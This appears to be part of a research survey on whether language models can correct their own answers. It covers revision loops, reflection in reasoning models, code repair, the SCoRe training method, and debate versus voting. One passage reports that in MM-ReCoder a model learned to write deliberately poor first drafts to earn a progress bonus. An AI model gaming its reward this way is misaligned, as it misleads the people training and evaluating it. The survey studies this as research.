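Tao and colleagues tested correction more cleanly by telling models only whether their first answer was right. They used the four-choice maths test on which revised answers had mostly resembled fresh ones. Guessing at random among the three remaining choices would correct a third of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%. GPT-4o did no better than guessing, at 33.4%. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only about 17%, often keeping the rejected answer or replacing it with another wrong one.

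The same models were fairly good at noticing errors on this test. Without feedback, they revised wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. Accuracy hardly changed, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't raise it. On the film ratings, where no calculation can expose a mistake, they revised wrong answers 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones. The weak step therefore differs by task, and the contrast in *RefineBench* does not show which step is weak for every kind of question.

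Results were similar on a task with many possible answers. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions for a standard test that could not already be in it. In one well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though most people first think of 10. Other models judged each attempt, and the original model then explained its failures and tried again.

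The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. The models retried only failed questions, so the share could not fall, and some second attempts would have succeeded by luck. When the models had to invent questions, the share rose from 17% to 28%, but fresh attempts at the original success rate would have raised it to as much as 31%. When the models could adapt existing trick questions, the share rose from 29% to 60%, well above the 49% that fresh attempts could have given. About 85% of failed revisions had the same type of fault as before.

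### Errors in a model's own text

A model may fail to correct an error in its own text even when it can correct the same error elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by planting identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. One model corrected a user's claim that the answer to 1 + 1 is 3, but left the same claim uncorrected in its own reply.

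Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text).

The blind spot is the percentage by which a model's accuracy falls when the error it has to correct is its own rather than a user's. A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could correct these errors but normally did not.

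Planted errors may differ from the ones models make themselves. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author was not enough to make models catch most real mistakes, perhaps because they did not know the right answers.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a related pattern in questions about medical images. For all six models tested, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was the model's own as when it came from another model. A model that accepted half of the other models' errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own. The odds estimates account for some models being more lenient and some models' errors being more convincing. Again, a model may accept its own error because of the same gap in knowledge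 that produced it, rather than because it prefers its own answers.

A model can also improve its text without recognising the improvement. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), small models wrote less toxic text after being told to avoid toxicity. The researchers then showed each model two versions from its own series of revisions and asked which was less toxic. Mistral 7B's revisions reduced toxicity more often than the model correctly identified the less toxic version. An instruction can therefore change a model's output even when the model is poor at judging it, so a better result does not prove that the model found a fault.

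### Tasks whose answers are easy to check

In a satisfiability problem, the solver gets a logical formula and has to choose true or false for each variable so that the whole formula is true. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or C)" is true if A and C are both true. Finding values that work for a long formula may take an enormous search, but checking proposed values only requires going through the clauses one by one.

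Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer such problems, harder reasoning tests and word games, then revise their answers once. On satisfiability, revision removed an average of 66% of the errors. They report the shares of all answers that went from wrong to right, went from right to wrong, or stayed the same. The correction rate, *c*, is the wrong-to-right share divided by the share that was wrong at the start. The error-introduction rate, *e*, is the right-to-wrong share divided by the share that was right at the start.

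On satisfiability, 17.9% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers went from wrong to right and 6.4% stayed wrong, so the correction rate was 17.9/24.3, or about 74%. No right answers became wrong, so *e* was zero, and accuracy would climb toward 100% if the rates stayed the same.

On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Haiku corrected about 20% of its wrong answers (12.75 of every 65) and made wrong about 38% of its right ones (13.25 of every 35). With these rates as *c* and *e*, accuracy would settle at *c*/(*c* + *e*), or about 34%, compared with 35% at the start.

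| Test | Model | First answers right | After one revision | *c* | *e* | Implied long-run accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
| Satisfiability | Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 89% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Mistral Large | 27.8% | 26.5% | 12% | 35% | 25% |
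| BBEH, multiple choice | DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0% | 42.8% | 11% | 8% | 58% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% | 88% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% | 14% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, few of Haiku's drafts were right. It ended with the right answer 23% of the time after a right draft and 12% of the time after a wrong one. The draft had so little influence that Haiku was close to answering afresh each time.

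The last column is extrapolated from a single round at temperature 0. If Haiku returns a wrong answer unchanged, the next round starts from the same text and will probably end the same way, so the 6.4% of formulas it still had wrong could stay wrong indefinitely. The published percentages fit a set of 234 formulas, of which Haiku solved 177 at first. It made none of those 177 answers wrong, but that is compatible with a true error-introduction rate of up to about 1.7%, which would lower the end point to about 98%.

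The rates at which a model spoils right answers and corrects wrong ones can also change sharply between rounds. In *RefineBench*, DeepSeek-R1's first revision spoiled about 6% of what was right and corrected about 3% of what was wrong, while its second spoiled 43% and corrected 14%. These figures seem to count individual checklist criteria, since far fewer whole answers passed. If the first revision's rates had held, 43% of the criteria would have been right after the second, but only 33% were.

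Stav and colleagues also used different procedures for the two tests. They asked directly for a revised answer on satisfiability, but had the model write a critique first on BBEH, and the critique may have caused some of the extra losses. Comparing tasks within BBEH avoids this problem. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated how easy it was to check answers to each task, and revision helped more on tasks with higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.65). Revision also helped more on tasks that needed more reasoning (0.54). On tasks that were hard to check and needed little reasoning, such as recommending films, it had little effect or did harm.

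Zhang's larger collection of open models shows a similar difference between tasks. One revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 models on the yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. A model can redo a calculation, but it has less to recompute when judging a passage yes or no. Starting accuracy may explain part of the difference, since a model that begins with more right answers has more of them to lose.

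Tao and colleagues claim that revision without outside information cannot reduce uncertainty about the answer. The satisfiability results contradict this, because the models received only the formula and their own draft. The claim fits better when a second pass only repeats the first.

### Reflection inside a model's own reasoning

Reasoning models write out long working before they reply and often continue after they have reached an answer, so they check themselves without a separate request. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 samples of working from each of eight such models on five sets of maths problems. They used another model to mark every point where an answer appeared.

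More than 90% of the models' reflections left the previous answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers, although 17% to 48% of the text came after the first answer.

The 2% figure makes reflection look weaker than it is, because most of the first answers were already right. It also excludes any errors that a model caught before its first complete answer. But even the total gain was small, and the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking would have been more useful.

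Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, compared a model's first complete solution with the alternatives it wrote later in the same chain of reasoning. They tested five models on the 2025 AIME and on difficult multiple-choice science questions. In all ten combinations of model and test, later solutions turned a right answer into a wrong one more often than the reverse. Only 1% to 8% of wrong first solutions were followed by a right one.

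The two studies agree that reflection seldom corrects a wrong first answer. They seem to disagree about whether it helps on balance, but they measured different things. Kang and colleagues compared the model's first answer with its final one, whereas Jiang and colleagues looked at the alternatives in between. A model can write a wrong alternative and still submit its first answer.

Jiang and colleagues also inserted a message saying there was an error early in the working. When the message came during the first solution, Qwen3-8B made a real correction 67% of the time. During later solutions, it mostly changed the wording and continued with the same faulty logic (64%) or refused to change anything (31%). This may be relevant to loops that keep all their drafts in context, since by the later solutions the model has a lot of text that follows from the error.

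*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) tested a small Qwen model (4 billion parameters) on simple arithmetic and equations, each with one planted mistake, and found that the model often identified the exact step with the mistake. However, the researchers had told it to look for an incorrect step, and a slip in a short calculation is easier to locate than a misunderstanding of the problem.

### Prompts that suggest a mistake

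A request to find an error implies that there is one. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of such hints with their FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then challenged each answer, right or wrong. In 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

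The wording of the challenge strongly affected accuracy. "Are you sure?" lowered it by 8.1 points and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9, although neither gave the model any information about the question.

All ten models nevertheless changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart. But 88.4% of its first answers were right. Changing 10.4% of those lowers accuracy by about 9.2 points, while changing 30.3% of the wrong ones would raise it by only 3.5 even if every new answer were correct. Accuracy should therefore fall by at least 5.7 points, which is close to the measured drop of 6.4.

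### Tests on models from 2026

The newest models do better, but the results still vary. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, on a decision that AI agents now make in computer research. Each model had to choose among four designs for part of a computer system, using a simulator in which the researchers had planted a flaw. The flaw always distorted the simulator's predictions, but in half of the 58 problems they still favored the best design.

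Always following the simulator, or always noticing a flaw and rejecting the recommendation, would work well on only half of the cases. Following it every time gives 50% accuracy. GPT-6 Sol reached 66% and Grok 4.7 67%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol came close to the nearly perfect scores they had with an accurate simulator.

These are the scores after a second turn, in which each model reviewed its choice and named any flaw it considered important. The review helped the strongest models return to valid recommendations they had abandoned, but it led several other models to make new errors. During the review, models could open files they had skipped, so some of the improvement may have come from reading more evidence.

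*AhaPro* (2026) compared models' initial and final answers on Chinese picture puzzles whose images stand for words. Qwen 3.7 Plus corrected 20 of its 203 wrong answers and changed four right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. These figures imply about 296 puzzles, so it lost only about 4% of its initially right answers. Of the 68 puzzles that both it and Qwen 3.8 Max got wrong at first, it corrected only four and Qwen 3.8 Max only ten.

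Longer loops seem to add little improvement. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tests a method for choosing where to interrupt a model's reasoning. The first of three correction rounds brought most of the improvement. When each new attempt replaced the old one, Qwen3-8B's accuracy peaked in the second round and fell slightly in the third, while Qwen3-4B's kept rising. Tao and colleagues also found almost no further gain after the first revision in tests of up to five passes.

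### Telling drift toward a prior from other losses

A fall in accuracy does not show that answers are moving toward a prior. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions, for example, fell far more than a return to its default answer distribution would cause. Huang and colleagues suggest that it fell because several wrong options in this test look plausible and the review prompt pushed the model to choose a different answer.

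Accuracy can also rise while a model's judgments move toward a general expectation, such as that most reasoning steps are sound. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini judged whether 1,000 reasoning steps were sound, and its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7% after it corrected its judgments. The published figures imply that about 84 of the steps were unsound. The model found about 18 of these before the correction and 17 after, so its accuracy improved only because it rejected fewer sound steps, 76 instead of 144. Calling every step sound would have scored about 92%. The study also used a separate diagnostic set, so the correction may not have been purely intrinsic.

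The direction in which models change their answers is better evidence of a pull toward priors than accuracy is. In the FlipFlop experiment, about 95% of GPT-4's changes on a yes-or-no legal task went from "no" to "yes", whereas nearly all of Llama 2 7B's went from "yes" to "no". Each model may be returning to an answer it prefers, or it may have given mostly one answer at first, which left few changes possible in the other direction. Comparing how often a model picks each option in its final answers and in fresh ones would separate these explanations.

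By this standard, the checking view fits the satisfiability results best. Most models made large gains there and changed few right answers to wrong ones, and a model can check a proposed solution directly against the formula. The results on the four-choice maths test, where revised answers mostly resembled fresh ones, fit a return to the default answer distribution. Haiku's results on BBEH are also consistent with such a return, but they are much weaker evidence for it, because gains and losses balance whenever revision leaves accuracy about the same, whatever the reason.

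Revised film ratings were less accurate than fresh ones, and this result fits a pull toward a general prior better than that of any other task here. The large losses on common-sense questions and in the FlipFlop experiment fit neither view well. In both cases, a prompt encouraged the model to doubt its answer, and the model could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones well enough to resist.

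## What tests, tools and training for correction add

A model that can't tell which of its answers are wrong can still improve them if an outside source identifies the errors. In *RefineBench*, for example, large models fixed most of their faults once the researchers told them which criteria they had missed. Developers can also use outside feedback only during training, so that the finished model corrects itself without it.

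### What a check removes and what it leaves

Suppose a model has to write a program that finds the median of a list, which is the middle value once the numbers are in order. Of its programs, 60% don't sort the list, 30% sort it but give a wrong result when the number of items is even, and only 10% are correct. A test runs each program on the list 3, 1, 2. The programs that don't sort the list return 1 and fail, while the rest return 2 and pass.

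If the loop asks for fresh programs until one passes, each program that can pass turns up in proportion to its default probability:

P(program | passes) = P(program) / (total probability of all programs that pass).

| Program | By default | After a test with three numbers | After a second test with four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't sort | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Sorts, but fails on even lists | 30% | 75% | 0% |
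| Correct | 10% | 25% | 100% |

The first test raises accuracy from 10% to 25%, but three quarters of the accepted programs are still wrong. Two programs pass the test, so the model's default probabilities determine how often each is accepted. A loop that amplifies the model's preferences, as a chain of maximising learners can, might end at the faulty program every time. Someone who looked only at the test results would miss this, because 99.4% of loops find a passing program within ten attempts.

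The formula is Bayes' rule, with the default distribution as the prior and the test result as the evidence. The same thing happened in Ren and colleagues' light puzzle, where two rules still fit every example even though the interpreter was reliable.

Real test suites have the same weakness. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* argues that without a full specification, tests can only partly check correctness, so some wrong programs will always pass. Training a model on the programs that pass can make the problem worse. In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement* (2024), a model wrote programs to answer questions about images, and researchers trained it on the programs that gave the right answer. This helped at first, but repeating it made the programs worse, because some had reached the right answer by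 faulty reasoning, which the training reinforced. Training became stable once people supplied corrected programs for the types of question the model kept getting wrong.

### Repairing programs

A check can reject an answer, but the model still has to produce a better one. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, each model wrote five Python or Java programs per task and then tried to repair the ones that failed. The model received either a critique alone or one with the full history of its earlier refinements.

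The first repair attempt produced about 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed. By then, the programs that eventually recovered were already 46 percentage points ahead of those that never did. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first programs for that task had passed.

That last figure suggests that repair mostly finds programs the model could have written anyway. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, at least one of four other attempts will succeed 76% of the time. If the chance is 1%, at least one will succeed only 4% of the time. A success among the first programs therefore indicates that the model already had a fair chance of solving the task. To show that repair adds something, researchers would have to compare it with the same number of fresh attempts.

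Among runs that never recovered, about 38% of those given only the critique and 49% of those given the full history repeated the same wrong program for ten attempts, even though a test rejected it each time. Providing the full history did not raise the recovery rate, and lowered it by 7.5 points on one set of competition problems.

*Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that use software tools to work on images. About 62% of cases succeeded on the first attempt, 70% by the second and 79% by the fifth. If every case had a 62% chance on every attempt, 86% would have succeeded by the second. After the third attempt, the agents mostly reused earlier plans with small changes.

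How much a check helps also depends on what it reports. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), seven models received the error messages from running their code and had up to five attempts to get it right. All seven improved. An error message often names the line at fault, which is information the model didn't have when it wrote the program. A wrong result gives it much less information. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), models quickly fixed syntax errors and crashes but struggled with logic errors. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving from round to round, while the others levelled off early.

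### The same loop without tests

In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two small models repeatedly look for bugs and fix them in C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests. The models saw only the current version of each program. Hidden tests measured whether it worked, but the models were not given the results.

The models kept reporting bugs in programs that had none. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs at temperature 0 and fixed one bug at a time, each round broke 29.3% of the working programs and repaired 6.2% of the broken ones. If those rates stayed the same, about 17% of the programs would work in the long run. For programs that were wrong from the start, the repair rate was only 2.3%. Rewriting the whole file did less damage, and on programs that started out wrong it repaired slightly more than it broke,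 10.1% against 7.3%.

In some runs, the model kept making and undoing the same change, and a few of these loops alternated between a working program and a broken one. A single test would have stopped such a loop at the working version. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* also found that *Self-Refine* did not reliably improve code on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

Making the model more reluctant to edit in general lowers both the rate at which it introduces errors and the rate at which it corrects them. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in Qwen2.5-7B that was associated with judging code to be buggy. When they suppressed it, the model stopped editing, so it neither broke working programs nor fixed broken ones. To introduce fewer errors without also correcting fewer, the model needs information about the particular program, which a test provides.

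### Search and other outside sources

Outside information is less decisive when the model has to interpret it. A search engine may return facts the model lacked, but the model still has to judge whether its answer is right. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared intrinsic methods with methods that use outside sources, on about 100 questions from each of several tests. The table gives average accuracy over several models for *Self-Refine*, which used no outside source, and for Reflexion, in which the model writes notes on its failures before trying again.

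| Test | Single answer | Self-Refine | Reflexion without tools | Reflexion with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts | 80.8% | 85.5% | 69.5% | 88.0% |
| Common sense | 80.0% | 81.1% | 63.9% | 82.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 18.6% | 40.7% | 19.3% | 26.9% |
| School maths | 86.5% | 91.7% | 67.6% | 89.9% |
| Algebra word problems | 61.2% | 69.5% | 48.3% | 68.2% |
| Competition maths | 75.1% | 81.8% | 65.0% | 81.4% |

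Reflexion did much better with tools than without them on every test, but *Self-Refine* did better still on four of the six. Tie and colleagues explain that Reflexion was designed to use tools, and that weaker models without them tended to get stuck on a wrong answer. Part of the difference may therefore come from running Reflexion without a component it needs, so the result may be weaker evidence for outside information than it appears.

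The tool-free version of Reflexion also accounts for most of the overall advantage of outside sources. Across the six tests, the three external methods with complete results improved on a single answer by an average of 5.3 points, compared with 0.9 for the four intrinsic methods. Without tool-free Reflexion, the average intrinsic gain rises to 5.0 points.

The intrinsic gains conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that unaided review usually makes answers worse. Low starting scores may explain some of the conflict. The science test normally offers four options, so guessing would score 25%, but single answers scored only 18.6%. A poor first prompt or strict scoring of answer format could explain this, and a second pass might then fix the format as well as the reasoning.

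### Checking proofs

In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues rank checkers by strength, from formal verifiers down to a model's assessment of its own work. They observe that systems with higher-ranked checkers improve more. Most mathematical systems that alternate between proving and checking use checkers that fall between these extremes.

Huang and Yang's olympiad loop ranks near the bottom, although it worked well. The checker and writer were the same model, so the checker had no extra facts, but it had a complete draft to examine, more room to reason and a narrower job. Its instructions were to skip steps that depended on an error but keep checking any independent parts of the proof. If it found a gap, it was to assume the step was true and continue. The writer could disagree with an objection, but was then encouraged to make the disputed passage clearer.

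A verifier trained on graded proofs can add more, because the grades contain information that the model writing the proofs may never have learned. The verifier can still be wrong, and a loop that selects the proofs it scores highly will pick some that it overrates.

Formal proof checkers avoid this problem. They accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, though they can't check whether the theorem states what its author meant. *CAPRI* (2026) used the proof checker Isabelle to check a language model's repairs to broken proofs, with three runs of each of 12 tasks. When the model had only one attempt, it produced a valid repair in 22 of the 36 runs. In the three set-ups that allowed further attempts, it did so in 29, 31 and 32 runs.

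The extra attempts made the model succeed more consistently, but on hardly any more tasks. With a single attempt, it repaired ten of the 12 tasks at least once, and with several it repaired ten or eleven. On the ten tasks it could repair, it succeeded in 22 of 30 single attempts, or 73%. One fresh attempt at each of the eight failures, with the same success rate, would have raised the total to about 28. The checker probably helped mainly by showing which attempts had failed, and less through whatever the model learned from the failures.

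### Training a model to correct itself

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, a method that uses an answer key only during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. SCoRe applies this to pairs of attempts at the same problem. In one example, the trained model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first gave 1. Asked to look for a possible error, it replaced 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, and correctly got 3.

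The researchers first tried the simpler method of training on examples in which a wrong answer was followed by a right one. This taught the model to correct the mistakes in the examples, but not the different mistakes it made after training. The model also learned to change its answers very little. When the researchers added examples in which both answers were right, revision no longer changed any answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

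Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar result, because a model can earn the full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it. SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, the model earns rewards only for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can improve its score only by revising. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, with a bonus for progress. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

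r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁),

apart from a penalty for straying too far from the original model. With α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3, two right answers earn 2, two wrong ones earn nothing, and spoiling a right answer costs 1.

The table below gives the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition maths problems. The last two columns convert the published shares of all answers into correction and error-introduction rates.

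| Method | First answers right | After one revision | Correction rate | Error-introduction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| *Self-Refine* prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 7% | 8% |
| Training on examples | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

SCoRe's correction rate was about six times its error-introduction rate, well above the ratio of 1.5 expected from a return to the default answer distribution, so the trained model did more than answer again. It also used computation more efficiently. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, voting on 32 fresh solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 and revising each once before the vote raised it by 10.5. However, Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one revision and warn that later ones may help less.

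### Better first answers or better revisions

Training can raise the final score by changing the model's default answers or by improving how it revises them. On the maths problems, the SCoRe-trained model's final accuracy was 23 points higher than the original model's. Most of the gain, 14.4 points, came from spoiling fewer right answers during revision. Better first answers contributed 7.4 points, and correcting more wrong answers added 1.2.

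In programming, by contrast, training did not improve Gemini 1.0 Pro's first attempts (52.4% correct, against 53.7% before), but it raised the share correct after revision from 56.7% to 64.6%, mostly because the model corrected more of its wrong programs. Here the training changed the model's ability to revise rather than its default answers, although the test contained only 164 problems.

Training that rewards only single answers improves first answers more than revision. When Kumar and colleagues left out the paired attempts, first answers on the maths problems reached 61.8%, slightly better than with SCoRe, but revision then lowered accuracy to 59.4%. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern inside reasoning models. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the first answer in the model's working by 7.7 points for one model and 4.6 for another, while the gain from later reflection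 grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. They also trained models on sets of worked solutions, varying the proportion that included a corrected mistake from none to all. This made no difference to how often the models corrected their own mistakes.

If training improves a model's first answers, a self-refinement loop will probably end at better answers too, even if it only returns to the model's default distribution. A rise in the loop's final accuracy after training is therefore not evidence that the model has learned to check its work.

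Rewarding revision alone causes other problems. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), a model trained only on revisions reached a correction rate of 12.1%, but its first answers became much worse. Training on both first answers and revisions avoided this. A bonus for progress can also reward bad first drafts. With α = 2 in the formula above, a model gets a higher reward if it starts with a wrong answer and then corrects it. SCoRe's first answers still improved, but in *MM-ReCoder* (2026), a model that turned images of charts into code learned to write extremely poor first versions, which left more room for improvement. Including the first version's score in the reward partly solved the problem. Under another training scheme, the model repeated its first version in 63% of cases.

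*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains revision in a separate stage and scores each kind of change. Correcting a wrong answer gets the highest score, followed by replacing one wrong answer with another, needlessly revising a right answer and, last, making a right answer wrong. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, SCoRe often ran out of context before it finished rewriting, because the second attempt had to fit into the same context window as the long reasoning in the first.

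A model trained to revise its answers may still judge objections poorly. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) showed models a rival answer with an argument for it. Qwen3-8B ended with the right answer 53.3% of the time when it had been right and the challenger wrong, and 84.1% of the time when the challenger had been right and it had been wrong. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 25.1% and 93.2%, so both models often gave way even when they were right. Training with SCoRe made their first answers more accurate, but they still abandoned right answers about as often as before.

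Abbasloo and Cheng then trained the models on objections that the models wrote themselves. The model answers, argues against its answer in a separate context, decides whether the objection is right and answers again. Both answers and the decision are scored against an answer key. The penalty for giving up a right answer equals the penalty for rejecting a right objection, so training rewards neither stubbornness nor constant surrender. Averaged over eleven outside challengers, the rate of giving up right answers was 25 points lower for Qwen and 36 points lower for Gemma than in versions trained in more ordinary ways. First answers did not get worse. When the researchers removed the content of the objections and the training signal that depended on it, between half and two thirds of the gain disappeared. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from weighing arguments rather than from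 a general reluctance to change answers.

### People who get feedback from the world

Reliable feedback does not always overcome a prior, even when people get it at every step. In *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, Thompson and Griffiths (2021) had 1,000 people design virtual arrowheads in chains of ten. Each person saw the previous design for three seconds and reconstructed it from memory. They then tried four variations, saw how each scored, and submitted a design for the next person. The score depended only on the arrowhead's width and length, and fell smoothly with distance from a single best design worth 1,000 points.

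Another 250 people only copied the designs, without scores. Their chains gave a separate measure of the prior, which centred on an arrowhead about 103 pixels wide and 108 long. The best design was near this arrowhead in some of the four versions of the task and further away in others.

| Best width | Best length | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 115 | 950 |
| 75 | 115 | 934 |
| 115 | 75 | 883 |
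| 75 | 75 | 856 |

Scores were lower where the best design was further from people's expectations, and they did not improve noticeably after the third generation. Feedback helped, since these designs scored better than those of the people who only copied. But the chains settled only about a third of the way from the expected design to the best one, at a width of about 94 when the best width was 75.

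The model that Thompson and Griffiths used explains this compromise. Suppose that in each generation, feedback closes a fraction *g* of the distance to the best design, while imperfect memory closes a fraction *m* of the distance to the expected one. The two pulls balance at

expected design + g/(g + m) × (best design − expected design).

This has the same form as the long-run accuracy of a loop, *c*/(*c* + *e*). A result of one third means that the prior pulled about twice as strongly as the feedback. If *m* were zero, even weak feedback would eventually lead to the best design. In a simulation of unbiased learners who tried four random variations and passed on the highest-scoring one, the chains approached the best design in all four versions.

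A self-refinement loop passes on its text exactly, so it doesn't lose information through memory as these people did. Rewriting can still pull each draft toward the model's habits, and feedback then has to undo that pull in every round. A loop with a reliable score can avoid most of this by revising the best version so far instead of always revising the latest one.

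## Whether using several samples or several models avoids shared errors

A developer without a reliable way to score answers could use a refinement loop's computation to generate several separate answers instead, then choose among them by vote. The vote removes many mistakes when they differ between answers, but not a mistake that most of the answers share.

### Voting over independent answers

If a model is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time with three independent answers, 68.3% with five, and about 85% with 25. With more than two options, the right answer only has to be the most common one, as on the pentagon problem. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that, when it is, the vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of answers grows.

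A fair test of a refinement loop compares it with voting, because refinement also uses extra computation. A draft followed by four rounds of critique and rewriting takes nine calls to the model, which could instead produce nine fresh answers for a vote, usually with shorter prompts. The model that Kumar and colleagues trained to correct itself did better than voting when both used the same amount of computation, but many studies of self-refinement compare the final answer only with the first draft.

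Voting also selects the model's most common answer even when that answer is wrong, which is why it failed on the nine AIME problems in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Extra samples also repeat one another. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) grouped solutions to the 2024 AIME problems by similarity of meaning. On average, two samples fell into about 1.2 groups and 32 samples into about 2.5. Repetition is harmless when the repeated answer is right, but the small models in this study solved few of these problems.

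### Debate among copies of one model

In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues proposed having several copies of a model answer independently, then read one another's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, a vote decides the final answer. The aim is for a copy with a wrong answer to correct it after reading a better argument.

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) showed theoretically that a debate between models with similar abilities or similar answers can converge on the majority opinion. If most of the models share a misconception, the debate can therefore end with all of them repeating it.

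Choi and colleagues measured how much debate adds to a vote. They used five copies of a model on seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense.

| Model | Single answer | Vote without debate | Vote after two rounds of debate | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

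Voting without debate needed five answers, while two rounds of debate needed 15. Qwen's result depends heavily on one test of 100 arithmetic problems, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six tests, voting averaged 73.2% and two rounds of debate averaged 73.4%. For Llama, voting was still 2.5 points ahead of debate when the arithmetic test was excluded.

Some of debate's earlier success may have come from how researchers' software read the answers. On school maths, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% when the software used an older method to extract the final number. When Choi and colleagues told the model to write its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. In *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried five debate methods on nine tests and also found no consistent advantage over simpler single-model strategies, even with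 more computation.

### Why debate can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain these results with the martingale property, which means that beliefs do not change on average. Falck and colleagues used the same property to test single models. In Choi and colleagues' mathematical model, each copy has a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. It then adds one to an answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer, including itself.

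Suppose three copies each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. After one round, each copy's weights add up to 8.

| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Each copy's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8, or 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8, or 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8, or 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8, or 75% |

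Weighting each new chance by its probability gives an average of exactly 60%. Some debates move toward the truth and others away from it, and the two effects cancel. A vote after this round is right 64.2% of the time, down from 64.8% before it, because an unlucky first round now affects all three copies.

The proof requires each copy's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the copies it reads. This holds when identical copies all read one another. The proof also assumes that copies count answers and ignore the reasons given for them.

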